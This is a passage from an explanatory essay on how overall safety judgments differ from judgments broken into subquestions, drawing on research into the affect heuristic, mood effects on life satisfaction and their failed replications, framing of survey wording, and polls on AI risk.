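# Overall judgments of a system's safety, and what changes when they are broken into subquestions

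## What is a global safety judgment, and what does it mean to break one up?

A global safety judgment is a single answer about a whole system, such as whether a reactor is safe, whether an aircraft may fly, or whether a program is fit to control a train. A specific judgment is an answer about one part, hazard or property, such as how often a sensor fails or whether a valve will close in time. Decomposition replaces the global judgment with a set of specific ones, then combines the answers using a recombination rule, such as multiplying, averaging, or arguing from several small claims to a large one.

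Engineers, decision analysts and psychologists have recommended decomposition for decades, though not always for the same reason. Splitting a question into subquestions can change the answer, and the new answer may be more or less accurate. Splitting can also make the answer easier for someone else to check, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Breaking up a global judgment appeals to people partly because they distrust the judgment itself. Someone who has to sum up a whole reactor in a word may be reporting little more than a feeling about reactors. Psychologists call such a feeling affect. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person may feel with or without being conscious of it. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by consulting that feeling. A global judgment may also show a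 framing effect, in which the answer changes with the wording or format although the facts stay the same. In an example from the reference entry *Affect heuristic*, the statement that 10 of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones will commit a violent act influences people more than the statement that such patients have a 10% chance of doing so.

A buyer is judging a hypothetical home battery, a cabinet on a garage wall that stores power from solar panels. After reading the brochure and a few reviews, the buyer rates the battery 6 on a scale from 1 (not at all safe) to 7 (very safe). Psychologists collect global judgments in much the same way. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, had students rate cars, chemical plants and other items on a seven-point scale from not at all risky to very risky. The same buyer then answers five subquestions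 on the battery scale: how safe the battery is from faults in its cells, in the electronics that control charging, in the casing and in the installation, and from anything else that could go wrong. The last subquestion is a catch-all branch, which covers every cause that nobody has named.

Suppose the buyer's ratings are 6, 6, 7, 2 and 5, with the 2 for installation because the local installer has never fitted a battery before. The average is 5.2, not far from the original 6. But a buyer who thinks a battery is only as safe as its worst part will take the lowest rating, 2, as the verdict. The two verdicts differ only because the same five answers were combined by different rules. So somebody still has to judge which rule suits the hazard, and people can dispute that judgment like any other.

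### Why experts judge the whole at once

*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) describes the judgments that safety assessors may have to make. Strigini, a software-reliability researcher, read the psychology of judgment with these assessors in mind. An assessor may have to say whether a design method suits its task, whether a safety analysis has left something out, or whether a particular failure rate is realistic. Strigini is most interested in global judgments, in which the assessor considers all the disparate evidence and decides whether a system is acceptable for use, or whether its probability of a certain failure is below a set limit.

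An assessor of safety-critical software has evidence about the design, the methods behind it, the quality-assurance organisation and the test results. None of this comes close to proving that the system has some very small probability of failing in an hour. Thomas points out in *Engineering Judgement* that even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less, and that testing cannot practically show a probability that low.

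If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough to make that chance 5% or less, which takes about 3/λ hours. For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure that Strigini takes from the debate about safety-critical software, it is about 340,000 years. Running many identical copies at once shortens the calendar time, but for most products not by enough to make the second test practical.

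In a later paper, *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, Strigini (2004) describes a regulator who faces an often unmanageable amount of evidence and must still make a simple decision about whether the system is safe enough to operate. Frequently no sound science connects the various kinds of evidence to the property being judged, so the decision relies on expert judgment. Nobody knows, for example, how much confidence a good development process should add to a year of successful operation.

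How well an expert can judge a system's safety depends on how the expert learned. Strigini's 1996 review treats expertise as trained pattern recognition and sets three conditions for acquiring it. The expert must have met a large and fair sample of similar problems, found out the correct answers, and had information relevant to those answers. An expert who says a product will fail less than once in 10⁹ hours would need to have watched a number of similar products demonstrate that rate, and no one has. Strigini gives more credence to an expert who predicts that a system will fall short of its target, because they may well have seen projects fail in the same way.

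Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. Despite coming from rival traditions in psychology, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues and an adequate chance to learn them. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse, and so do neonatal intensive care nurses who spot an infection before the blood test does. Long-range political forecasters do not. People can't tell from their own confidence whether their intuition is skilled, because confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. A safety assessor with a thick, consistent but uninformative file can therefore feel confident without good grounds.

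Kahneman and Klein also argue that expertise is usually uneven. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at picking up signs of fraud. Strigini similarly expects engineers to be fairly reliable at finding design errors but unreliable at estimating the probabilities of rare events. He acknowledges that most of the experiments he cites used lay subjects and that his selection leans towards the pessimistic side of an ongoing dispute. However, the point about feedback follows from the rarity of the failures, so it does not depend on those experiments.

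The best argument for decomposition in safety work is that people judge some questions more reliably than others. If an engineer can judge a weld but not a power station, it makes sense to ask about the weld. Strigini (2004) writes that a large part of the purpose of a structured case for a system is to move reliance on judgment towards issues where people can trust it, though he doubts that current practice does so effectively. He also insists that judgment never disappears, because somebody must accept each small step without further argument or the case would never end.

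### Numbers, ratings and claims

People split judgments in three quite different ways, and findings about one do not automatically carry over to another.

A number splits into factors. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, as quoted by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, advised people to divide a complex problem, think straight about the simpler pieces and join the results with "a logical glue". Armstrong and his co-authors asked students how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. One group answered directly. Another estimated the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, the number each smoker got through in a day and the number of cigarettes in a pound, then did the same for pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, and finally estimated the share that went abroad. Arithmetic did the rest: multiplication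 within each product, addition across the four, and a correction for exports. (The split estimates usually came closer to the truth, with exceptions that matter.)

For the battery, the buyer would estimate the chance of a fire from each cause over ten years. Suppose the figures are 1 in 10,000 for the cells, 1 in 20,000 for charging control, 1 in 50,000 for the casing, 1 in 2,000 for installation and 1 in 10,000 for anything else. If the causes are independent, multiplying the five chances of no fire gives 0.99923, so the chance of a fire is about 1 in 1,300, and installation accounts for nearly two thirds of it. But the causes may not be independent, since a power surge might damage the cells and the charging control together. A buyer who is too optimistic about one part is also probably too optimistic about the others, and the chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*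 warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

An evaluation splits into rated attributes, and there may be no true number behind the answer. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had people give colleges both a holistic rating, which was one overall evaluation with all the characteristics in mind, and disaggregated ratings, one for each characteristic. The researchers then combined the separate ratings, using either equal weights or weights based on the "importance points" that participants had assigned. The buyer's five marks out of 7 are ratings of this kind. Their average of 5.2 summarizes opinions and doesn't translate directly into fires per thousand houses.

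A claim can be split into subclaims. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI, says a structured argument is usually a tree of steps, each justifying a claim from lower claims, evidence, or both. Engineers build such trees in safety cases, documents in which they argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The top claim is the overall conclusion, which for the battery might be that the unit will not set fire to a house during ten years of ordinary use. The subclaims would be that cell faults do not spread, that the control unit prevents overcharging, and so on, ending with a claim that no other cause is serious. The recombination rule is now an inference: if all five subclaims hold, the top claim follows. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) state explicitly in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that people have to assess this reasoning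 as well as the evidence.

A mistake in one part affects the result differently in each case. An estimator who doubles one factor doubles the product. A rater who scores one of five equally weighted attributes two points too high raises the average by only 0.4. In an argument, one false subclaim can leave the conclusion with no support, even if the others are sound. Splitting can also introduce new mistakes. Strigini's 2004 paper warns that people who divide a complex model into submodels may unintentionally add assumptions or use the same quantity in subtly inconsistent ways.

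### Three tests of a judgment

The most obvious test is closeness to a known answer, and weather forecasters face a version of it every day. Armstrong and colleagues chose questions with known answers so that they could use this test. They scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5.

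Stability is the second test. A good judge should give the same answer whenever the evidence is the same, even if irrelevant details change. If the buyer's 6 falls to 4 when the brochure changes from green to grey, the rating reflects something besides safety. Instability also makes judgments less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that weighted the scales as that clinician seemed to. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own policies inconsistently.

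The third test is agreement between judges. If two competent assessors reach opposite verdicts from the same file, at least one is wrong. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) used this test at scientific conventions, where some people gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. The separate ratings produced more agreement in four of six sessions. Greater agreement does not establish that the raters picked out the better talks.

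A split can pass one of these tests and fail another. Narrow questions leave less room for personal interpretation, so five assessors of the home battery might agree closely on all five subquestions. But if they have all overlooked damp in the connectors, they will agree on a wrong answer. A judge who gives every battery a 6 is stable but isn't distinguishing safe batteries from dangerous ones. Accuracy can also improve while agreement falls. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and three people who estimate it directly all say 50. After a split they say 80, 100 and 125. They now disagree, but each is closer to the truth. Agreement and accuracy can rise together, as they did in *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), a study of ratings of videotaped lectures that measured each separately.

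Expert engineers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Strigini's 1996 review describes an experiment in which expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters. The embankment collapsed at a height between the two, outside the 95% confidence limits of both groups. An engineer in either group could have been reassured by colleagues who made similar predictions.

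In that case somebody could build the embankment and watch it fall, but safety judgments can rarely be tested this way. Strigini imagines an expert who has assessed twenty products over a career and judged that each had less than some tiny probability of causing an accident in the next fifty years. None has yet had an accident. If the expert's figure was 1 in 10,000 and the true probability was 1 in 100, there would still be about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that all twenty products would go the full fifty years without an accident. The expert would therefore probably retire without seeing one, despite being wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even an accident may not settle whether an estimate was right. Strigini reports that well over a decade after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, analysts still disagreed about whether and how far it refuted the Reactor Safety Study, the official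 American estimate of nuclear accident risk.

Most research on safety judgments therefore has to rely on stability and agreement, or take its evidence on accuracy from judgments of quantities that someone has counted, such as tobacco harvests. When an expert has no adequate track record, Strigini suggests asking whether the expert can explain how they used the evidence well enough for another person to check the inference independently. Another person could check the battery buyer's 2 by calling the installer, but could do little to check the 6.

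## Do overall judgments rest on feeling more than judgments about particular parts do?

The battery buyer's 6 for overall safety might reflect the brochure or a good mood that afternoon. If moods and likings affect the 6 but not the 2 for installation, that is a good reason to ask about installation. The idea that feelings affect overall judgments but not specific ones comes mostly from research on happiness. Survey researchers ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, which is a global judgment, and with their work, housing or income, which are specific ones. An experimenter can put people in a better or worse mood and see which answers change.

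### Mood and life satisfaction

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported the founding experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life. Those who had described a happy event gave higher ratings. Schwarz and Clore wanted to know whether sad memories lowered ratings through the feeling they produced or by giving people an extra sad fact to consider when judging their lives.

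Schwarz and Clore therefore gave some students another explanation for the feeling. They used a small, dark, soundproofed room, which they describe in *Mood as Information*, written 20 years later. They told some students that people who spent time in the room complained of feeling tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told a control group nothing. A student who blames the room for a low mood still has the sad memory in mind, but no longer has reason to treat the mood as evidence about their life. Among students who were told the room made people tense and depressed, the sad mood did not lower the ratings.

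In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people from the University of Illinois student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a new spell of rain. People were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days. But the difference disappeared if the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from out of town, first asked how the weather was down there. This question did not change people's mood, which the interviewers measured at the end of the call. People called on rainy days felt just as gloomy, but they had stopped treating the gloom as evidence about their lives. In both experiments, having another explanation for a bad mood kept it from lowering the ratings, but a good mood raised them with or without another explanation.

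Unlike those two experiments, *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life* (1987), by Schwarz, Fritz Strack and two colleagues, compared overall judgments with specific ones. Interviewers telephoned 55 men after live broadcasts of two games in the 1982 World Cup. The German team's result affected how satisfied the men were with their lives in general, but not how satisfied they were with their work or income.

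In the second study, 22 language students answered questions in either a friendly office or a small, dirty, overheated laboratory with flickering lights and a bad smell. As expected, the students in the laboratory were less satisfied with life as a whole. But they were more satisfied with their own housing, presumably because they compared it with the laboratory. Even a judgment that isn't affected by a person's mood can depend on the surroundings in which they make it.

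Schwarz and Strack, in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions. To judge life as a whole properly, a person would have to make many comparisons without clear criteria and then combine them into one verdict. Consulting their mood is much less work. A question about income is easier to answer properly, because most people know what they earn and have some idea what their colleagues earn. Schwarz and Strack propose that someone asked about life as a whole first checks whether their mood seems informative and, if it does, reports it. If they feel little, or have reason to distrust the mood, they think of relevant facts and compare them with a standard. With specific questions, people usually go straight to the comparison. When other researchers asked samples of Canadian adults how they had judged their well-being, between 41% and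 53% of the reasons referred to how they felt at that moment.

A feeling can even reverse how a remembered event affects an overall judgment. In an experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, people recalled a good or a bad event from their past and then rated their well-being on an 11-point scale. Among those who wrote only a few words about the event, people who recalled a bad one gave higher ratings (8.4 against 6.8), because the present looked good by comparison. Among those who wrote one or two vivid pages, which put them in the mood of the event, people who recalled a bad one gave lower ratings (7.9 against 9.1). By analogy, though nobody seems to have tested this, a one-line entry about an old accident might make a safety assessor think better of the present system, while ten pages of testimony about the same accident might have the opposite effect.

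### What larger samples showed

Most of these experiments were very small. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a review by Yap and colleagues, who collected as many studies of mood and life satisfaction as they could find. The studies averaged 11 people per experimental group and reported very large effects, with d typically between 1 and 2.5, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. With two groups of 11, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 1.3 or more. If the true effect is much smaller, most such studies will miss it, and the few that detect it will exaggerate its size.

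Lucas also argues that the reported effects are too large to fit the theory. A sad memory is supposed to lower mood, which then lowers satisfaction, so the total effect has to be smaller than either step. If a sad memory lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations, the memory should lower satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. But the published effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the effects such procedures usually have on mood.

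Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and the combined effect was a d of about 0.15, less than a tenth of the average in the original work. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the good-mood group would give a higher rating than one from the bad-mood group about 54% of the time, compared with 76% for a d of 1. A study would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.15.

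The weather effect has fared worse. In Schwarz and Clore's study, people interviewed on sunny days averaged 6.57 on a ten-point scale, and those interviewed on rainy days averaged 4.86 (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2012, *Subjective Well-Being*). *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) compares this gap of 1.7 points with the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. It is hard to believe that one day's weather makes a bigger difference than that. Lucas and a colleague found no systematic effect of weather on life satisfaction among almost a million Americans.

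Feddersen and colleagues found that weather had a tiny effect on life satisfaction in a large Australian survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. A day one standard deviation sunnier than average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from zero to ten. Life satisfaction differed by only 0.32 points between the most and least favourable combinations of sunshine, air pressure and wind in the data. Simonsohn describes these results, from about 90,000 observations, as basically zero.

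Simonsohn argues that the original result came from low ratings on the rainy days, which were much like the days before them. He is answering a possible defense of the original, that the first warm day of spring has a special effect which an average over the whole year would miss. Schwarz told Simonsohn that the 1983 experiment was about whether people misattribute their moods, and that the replications did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the weather data do not refute the general theory that people use mood as information. The nine experiments by Yap and colleagues are better evidence about that theory, because they tested the effect of mood itself. Their results are compatible with the theory but suggest that the effect is small.

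The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects to Schwarz and Strack's broader conclusion. In *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on his blog Replication Index, he argues that an experiment designed to make mood prominent makes people likely to rely on it, so it can show only that they *may* do so, not how they usually answer. Schwarz and Strack had pointed out that when people answer the same life-satisfaction question twice, their answers correlate at only around 0.4, and never above 0.6 even within an hour. Schimmack replies that any single question is noisy, and that scales with several questions reach correlations above 0.8 over a month. People whose moods change daily could hardly be so consistent if they mainly reported their moods. In a study that Lucas describes, Eid and Diener followed people for three months and found that their moods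 varied considerably while their life satisfaction did not.

If researchers' estimates of the spread of answers in the 1983 weather study are roughly right for such questions, the smaller effect, a d of 0.15, is about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. A specific question that eliminated the influence of mood entirely would remove only that much error. Breaking up a global judgment mainly to protect it from passing moods therefore guards against a fairly minor error.

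The contrast between global and specific questions might still be real, even if the effect on the global ones is small. Feddersen and colleagues tested this in the same Australian survey, using nine questions about satisfaction with specific things such as jobs, finances, health, and safety, and found almost no significant weather effects. The effect on overall life satisfaction also shrank as people gained experience with the survey, which fits the idea that people rely on irrelevant cues when a question is hard and do so less with practice. But with effects of a hundredth of a point, one question could easily reach statistical significance and another miss it without any real difference between them.

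Other studies have found mixed results. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers successfully induced good and bad moods and found that these had little or no effect on what people reported about their working conditions, health and personality. A looser analysis, with a high risk of false positives, found hints of an effect on job satisfaction and on whether people felt they had too much to do. But *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which people's natural moods correlated with their judgments about things unrelated to themselves. For instance, happy people thought good weather more likely, and that is a specific judgment. Because the researchers measured people's existing moods instead of changing them, something else about cheerful people might explain the difference. Even so,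 it would be wrong to assume that asking a narrow question prevents mood from affecting the answer.

### Feelings about the thing being judged

Rain is almost no evidence of how a person's life is going, so its influence on that judgment looks like a mistake. A feeling about nuclear power, however, concerns the thing being judged and may preserve something the person once learned about it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes "risk as feelings", fast and instinctive reactions to danger, from "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and deliberation. The affect heuristic is a case of risk as feelings.

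The first evidence for the heuristic is that people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is not very risky, and vice versa. Finucane and colleagues argue that in the real world risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because society tends to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. They explain the pattern by proposing that people base both judgments on the same feeling, so someone who likes solar power will rate its benefits as high and its risks as low.

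Their first experiment tested this by limiting people's time. If consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing pros and cons, people short of time should rely on feeling more, and the inverse relationship should become stronger. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit.

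The hurried students did show the stronger relationship. For chemical plants, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.62 under time pressure and −0.10 without it, where a negative correlation means that students who saw more benefit than their classmates tended to see less risk. For alcoholic drinks the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. The averages over all 23 items were −0.37 and −0.12. Finucane and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because they were extreme. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, even with a one-sided test.

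The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took about 101 seconds to make their 23 risk ratings and the others about 127, a difference of roughly one second per rating. It is a little surprising that one second could change the answers about chemical plants so much, and with a sample of 54, chance could have played a large part.

In the second experiment, 219 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each student's passages covered only risk or only benefit. For example, one passage on nuclear power said that the industry had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health. It mentioned no advantage of nuclear power over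 other sources of electricity.

After students read the passage, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. The same thing happened in most of the other conditions. Across the 12 combinations of technology and passage, the change in the rating that the passage was about had a correlation of −0.75 with the change in the other rating.

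The results for individual students were less consistent. The passages changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those 331 cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45%, did not change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The feeling influenced the students' answers, since the predicted shift was about twice as common as its opposite, but it did not determine them.

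Judgments of nuclear power's risk and benefit are more specific than an overall judgment of it, but feeling seems to have influenced them too. A person who splits "Should we build this?" into "How risky is it?" and "How useful is it?" may get two answers that reflect the same feeling. However, "How risky is nuclear power?" still covers an entire technology, and nobody asked the students about parts such as cooling pumps or containment buildings. The experiments therefore don't show whether feeling matters less as the questions become more detailed.

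Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found that activities rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, even when different people gave the two ratings. A wish to look consistent cannot explain that result, because each of those people rated only risk or only benefit. The study used valid responses from 575 Swedish adults, some of whom rated only the risks of 64 activities, some only the benefits and some both. Across activities, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people gave them.

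Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic, but the result may also reflect the activities on their list, which included taking ecstasy and having an affair as well as vaccination and reading a book. People could reasonably judge, without relying on feeling, that the first two are riskier and less beneficial than the last two. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together assumed that society had eliminated whatever is both dangerous and useless, and a list that includes illegal drugs doesn't fully meet that assumption. Averaging over many people also makes such a pattern look especially strong. In the group that rated both risk and benefit, the correlation for a typical individual was −0.50. The Oregon experiment is more convincing because it kept the technology the same and changed only what people had read about it.

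### The halo effect, and which comes first

Finucane and colleagues compare their Oregon result to the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls ratings of separate attributes towards it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than he thought the qualities themselves could. However, he could not rule out that the fitter men really were better leaders.

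In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while students who saw the cold version found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both films, so the overall impression must have changed the specific judgments. The students did not notice this, and those who saw the cold version believed instead that his irritating features had made them dislike him.

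Their mistake concerns the direction of cause and effect, which risk researchers also dispute. Finucane and colleagues assume that the feeling about a technology comes first and guides judgments of its risks and benefits. In an older tradition of attitude research, associated with Martin Fishbein, specific beliefs come first and the attitude follows from them. The usual formula for a person's attitude is A = Σ bᵢeᵢ, where bᵢ is how strongly they believe that the thing has attribute i and eᵢ is how good or bad they consider that attribute. On this view, people dislike nuclear power because they believe that it can melt down and leaves dangerous waste.

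The Oregon experiment does not settle the dispute, because its explanation needs effects in both directions. In this explanation, learning something specific about accidents made students like nuclear power more, and liking it more made them rate its benefits more highly. But the questionnaire asked only about risk and benefit, so the liking is an inference. The result can also be explained without it. The students had to say how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole". Someone could reasonably take that to mean the benefit after subtracting the harm, in which case learning that the harm is small should raise the rating. Finucane and colleagues knew that people might give such net ratings and ran the time-pressure experiment partly to rule this out. It is not obvious why hurrying people would make them subtract more, so the two experiments together make a better case for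 the affect heuristic than either does alone, though neither measured how much the students liked anything.

How much splitting improves a judgment depends heavily on whether feeling shapes the judgments of the parts or arises from them. If the battery buyer loves the brand and therefore marks every part one point too high, the average of the five marks is also one point too high, as wrong as an overall rating with the same bias. Averaging partly cancels unrelated errors, but this error is the same in all five marks. If instead the buyer's enthusiasm came from beliefs about the cells and the casing, the buyer's answers to the subquestions give the beliefs behind the overall judgment, and another person can examine each one and perhaps correct it. Both probably happen, and the answers alone do not show how much each contributes.

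A recent survey of attitudes to AI shows the difficulty. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed answers that 5,255 American adults gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. Pew asked how concerned they were about six problems: bias in AI decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. These problems are fairly separate, since AI could destroy a lot of jobs without being biased, or spread falsehoods without putting anyone out of work.

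People's answers to the six questions were still associated. Rafe and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and every pair of concerns scored between 0.33 and 0.45. They also sorted the respondents into four groups with similar patterns of answers. In the largest, with 43% of the sample, the most common answer to all six questions was "very concerned". In another, with about 18%, it was "somewhat concerned" for all six. A further 29% were in a group the researchers call "Extreme Alarm". Only the smallest group, with about 11%, had no dominant answer. Most people seem to have applied a general level of worry about AI to each problem.

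Groups with more concern about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards more serious problems in their own communities. Rafe and colleagues connect this to the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape what they fear across many areas of life. If so, people's feeling about AI may not be the source of their specific concerns about it, because both would follow from their worldview.

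But a survey at a single point in time cannot show what causes what. Some people also tend to choose the strong end of any scale, which would make their answers about AI and about traffic rise together. This tendency might also help explain why the six concerns, which all used the same five-point scale, were less closely associated with questions about trust in AI and its regulation, which used a different format. People's views on whether AI would drive better or worse than humans do not fit a single level of worry, because they depended on how much people trusted AI and not simply on how concerned they were.

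### From life satisfaction to the safety of systems

No published experiment appears to have changed people's mood, or their liking for a technology, and then compared the effect on "this system is safe" with the effect on judgments about the system's parts. The Australian survey comes closest, but the safety question among its nine specific ones was about people's satisfaction with their own safety, not about whether something like a train's brakes will work. The claim that overall safety judgments rest more on feeling than specific ones do is therefore based on an analogy with life satisfaction, where the original effects have mostly shrunk.

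The analogy has some merit. Giving one verdict on the safety of a whole plant is hard in much the same way as summing up a life, and Schwarz and Strack's theory predicts that feeling will matter most when a question is that hard. But the students in these experiments spent seconds or minutes on questions with no consequences for them, while a safety assessor may spend months with the file and have to defend the verdict to colleagues. Much of the evidence on feelings about technology also comes from undergraduates, and it may not apply well to assessors.

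A more basic problem is that the theory is about hard questions, and specific questions are not always easier. People find it easier to judge their income than their life because they know their income well and can compare it with other people's. The battery buyer has no such knowledge of charging electronics. Asked how safe they are, the buyer may have only a feeling about the brand to go on, and might well have found the whole battery easier to judge, since the reviews at least covered that. An engineer who tests charging circuits could answer the same subquestion from knowledge.

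## How much does the wording of a safety question change the answer?

An interviewer could ask the battery buyer whether the battery is safe or whether it is unsafe, and could ask for a rating, a percentage or odds. If the answer changes when "safe" becomes "unsafe", or when a percentage becomes odds, that is a framing effect. The interviewer could also ask about this battery on this garage wall instead of home batteries in general, or ask the buyer to rate the installer first. These changes can alter what the question means, and if they do, a different answer may be reasonable.

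### Safe or unsafe

In *What I say depends on how you ask*, Bloem and Rahman (2024) tested positive and negative versions of the same statements on 3,931 people in Bangladesh. A random half received statements such as "Mobile banking is safe for saving money", and the others received the same statement with "unsafe". Bloem and Rahman counted people as thinking it safe if they agreed with the first version or disagreed with the second. The negative wording lowered the share who thought mobile banking safe for savings by 13.9 percentage points, safe for transactions by 16.5 and trustworthy by 17.7. Statements about cost and convenience showed the same pattern, with effects from 7 to 21 points. Dunsch and colleagues (2018) found similar effects in patient satisfaction surveys.

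The difference between the two wordings more likely comes from people who tend to agree with whatever statement they receive than from people who think mobile banking is neither safe nor unsafe. Someone who rejected both statements would count as favourable under the negative wording and unfavourable under the positive one, which is the opposite of what happened.

Survey designers often mix positive and negative statements in the hope that the biases cancel. Both versions of this questionnaire contained three of each, but the biases did not cancel because wording affected some statements more than others. When Bloem and Rahman combined the six answers into an index, heads of households averaged 0.05 with one version and −0.33 with the other. Breaking a safety judgment into several ratings and averaging them could cause the same problem. Bloem and Rahman recommend randomizing the wording and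 reporting the two results as bounds.

Wording can also affect people's choices more than the number it describes. In the last experiment of *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading how often attempts to replicate a scientific finding had succeeded, or how often they had failed. When the replication rate was 92%, 93% of people who read about the successes chose the drug Trocamazor, compared with 42% of those who read about the failures. When the rate was 43%, the figures were 80% and 43%. More than doubling the replication rate made almost no difference to those who read about failures. The groups had only about 50 to 60 people each, but the 51-point gap at the 92% rate is far too large to be due to chance.

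Rewording does not always matter this much. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and in April YouGov tested three ways of asking Americans about it. The first was a plain question about whether they would support or oppose a pause. The second began by mentioning the letter and its signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the third added the critics' reply that AI research could bring enormous benefits. Support was 57% (58% in some accounts) for the first version, 61% for the second and 60% for the third. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for these versions.

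Each version had about 330 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7 points. The test could easily have missed an effect of 5 points, though probably not one as large as those in Bangladesh. All three versions asked whether people would "support or oppose" the pause, so people who tend to say yes had no single statement to agree with. That may be why the wording mattered less, but YouGov did not test an agree-or-disagree version.

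Support varied more between polls than between wordings. In a poll earlier in April, YouGov found 69% support using the wording that mentioned only the fears raised in the letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then polled 2,444 Americans and estimated support at 51%. Its question included an opposing view and used "some" instead of the number of technology leaders who had signed the letter. But the polls also differed in their samples and dates, and Rethink Priorities reported that 20% of respondents were neutral, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to wording.

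### Percentages and odds

When a risk is far below 1%, the format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates. The clearest example comes from research alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chances of global catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

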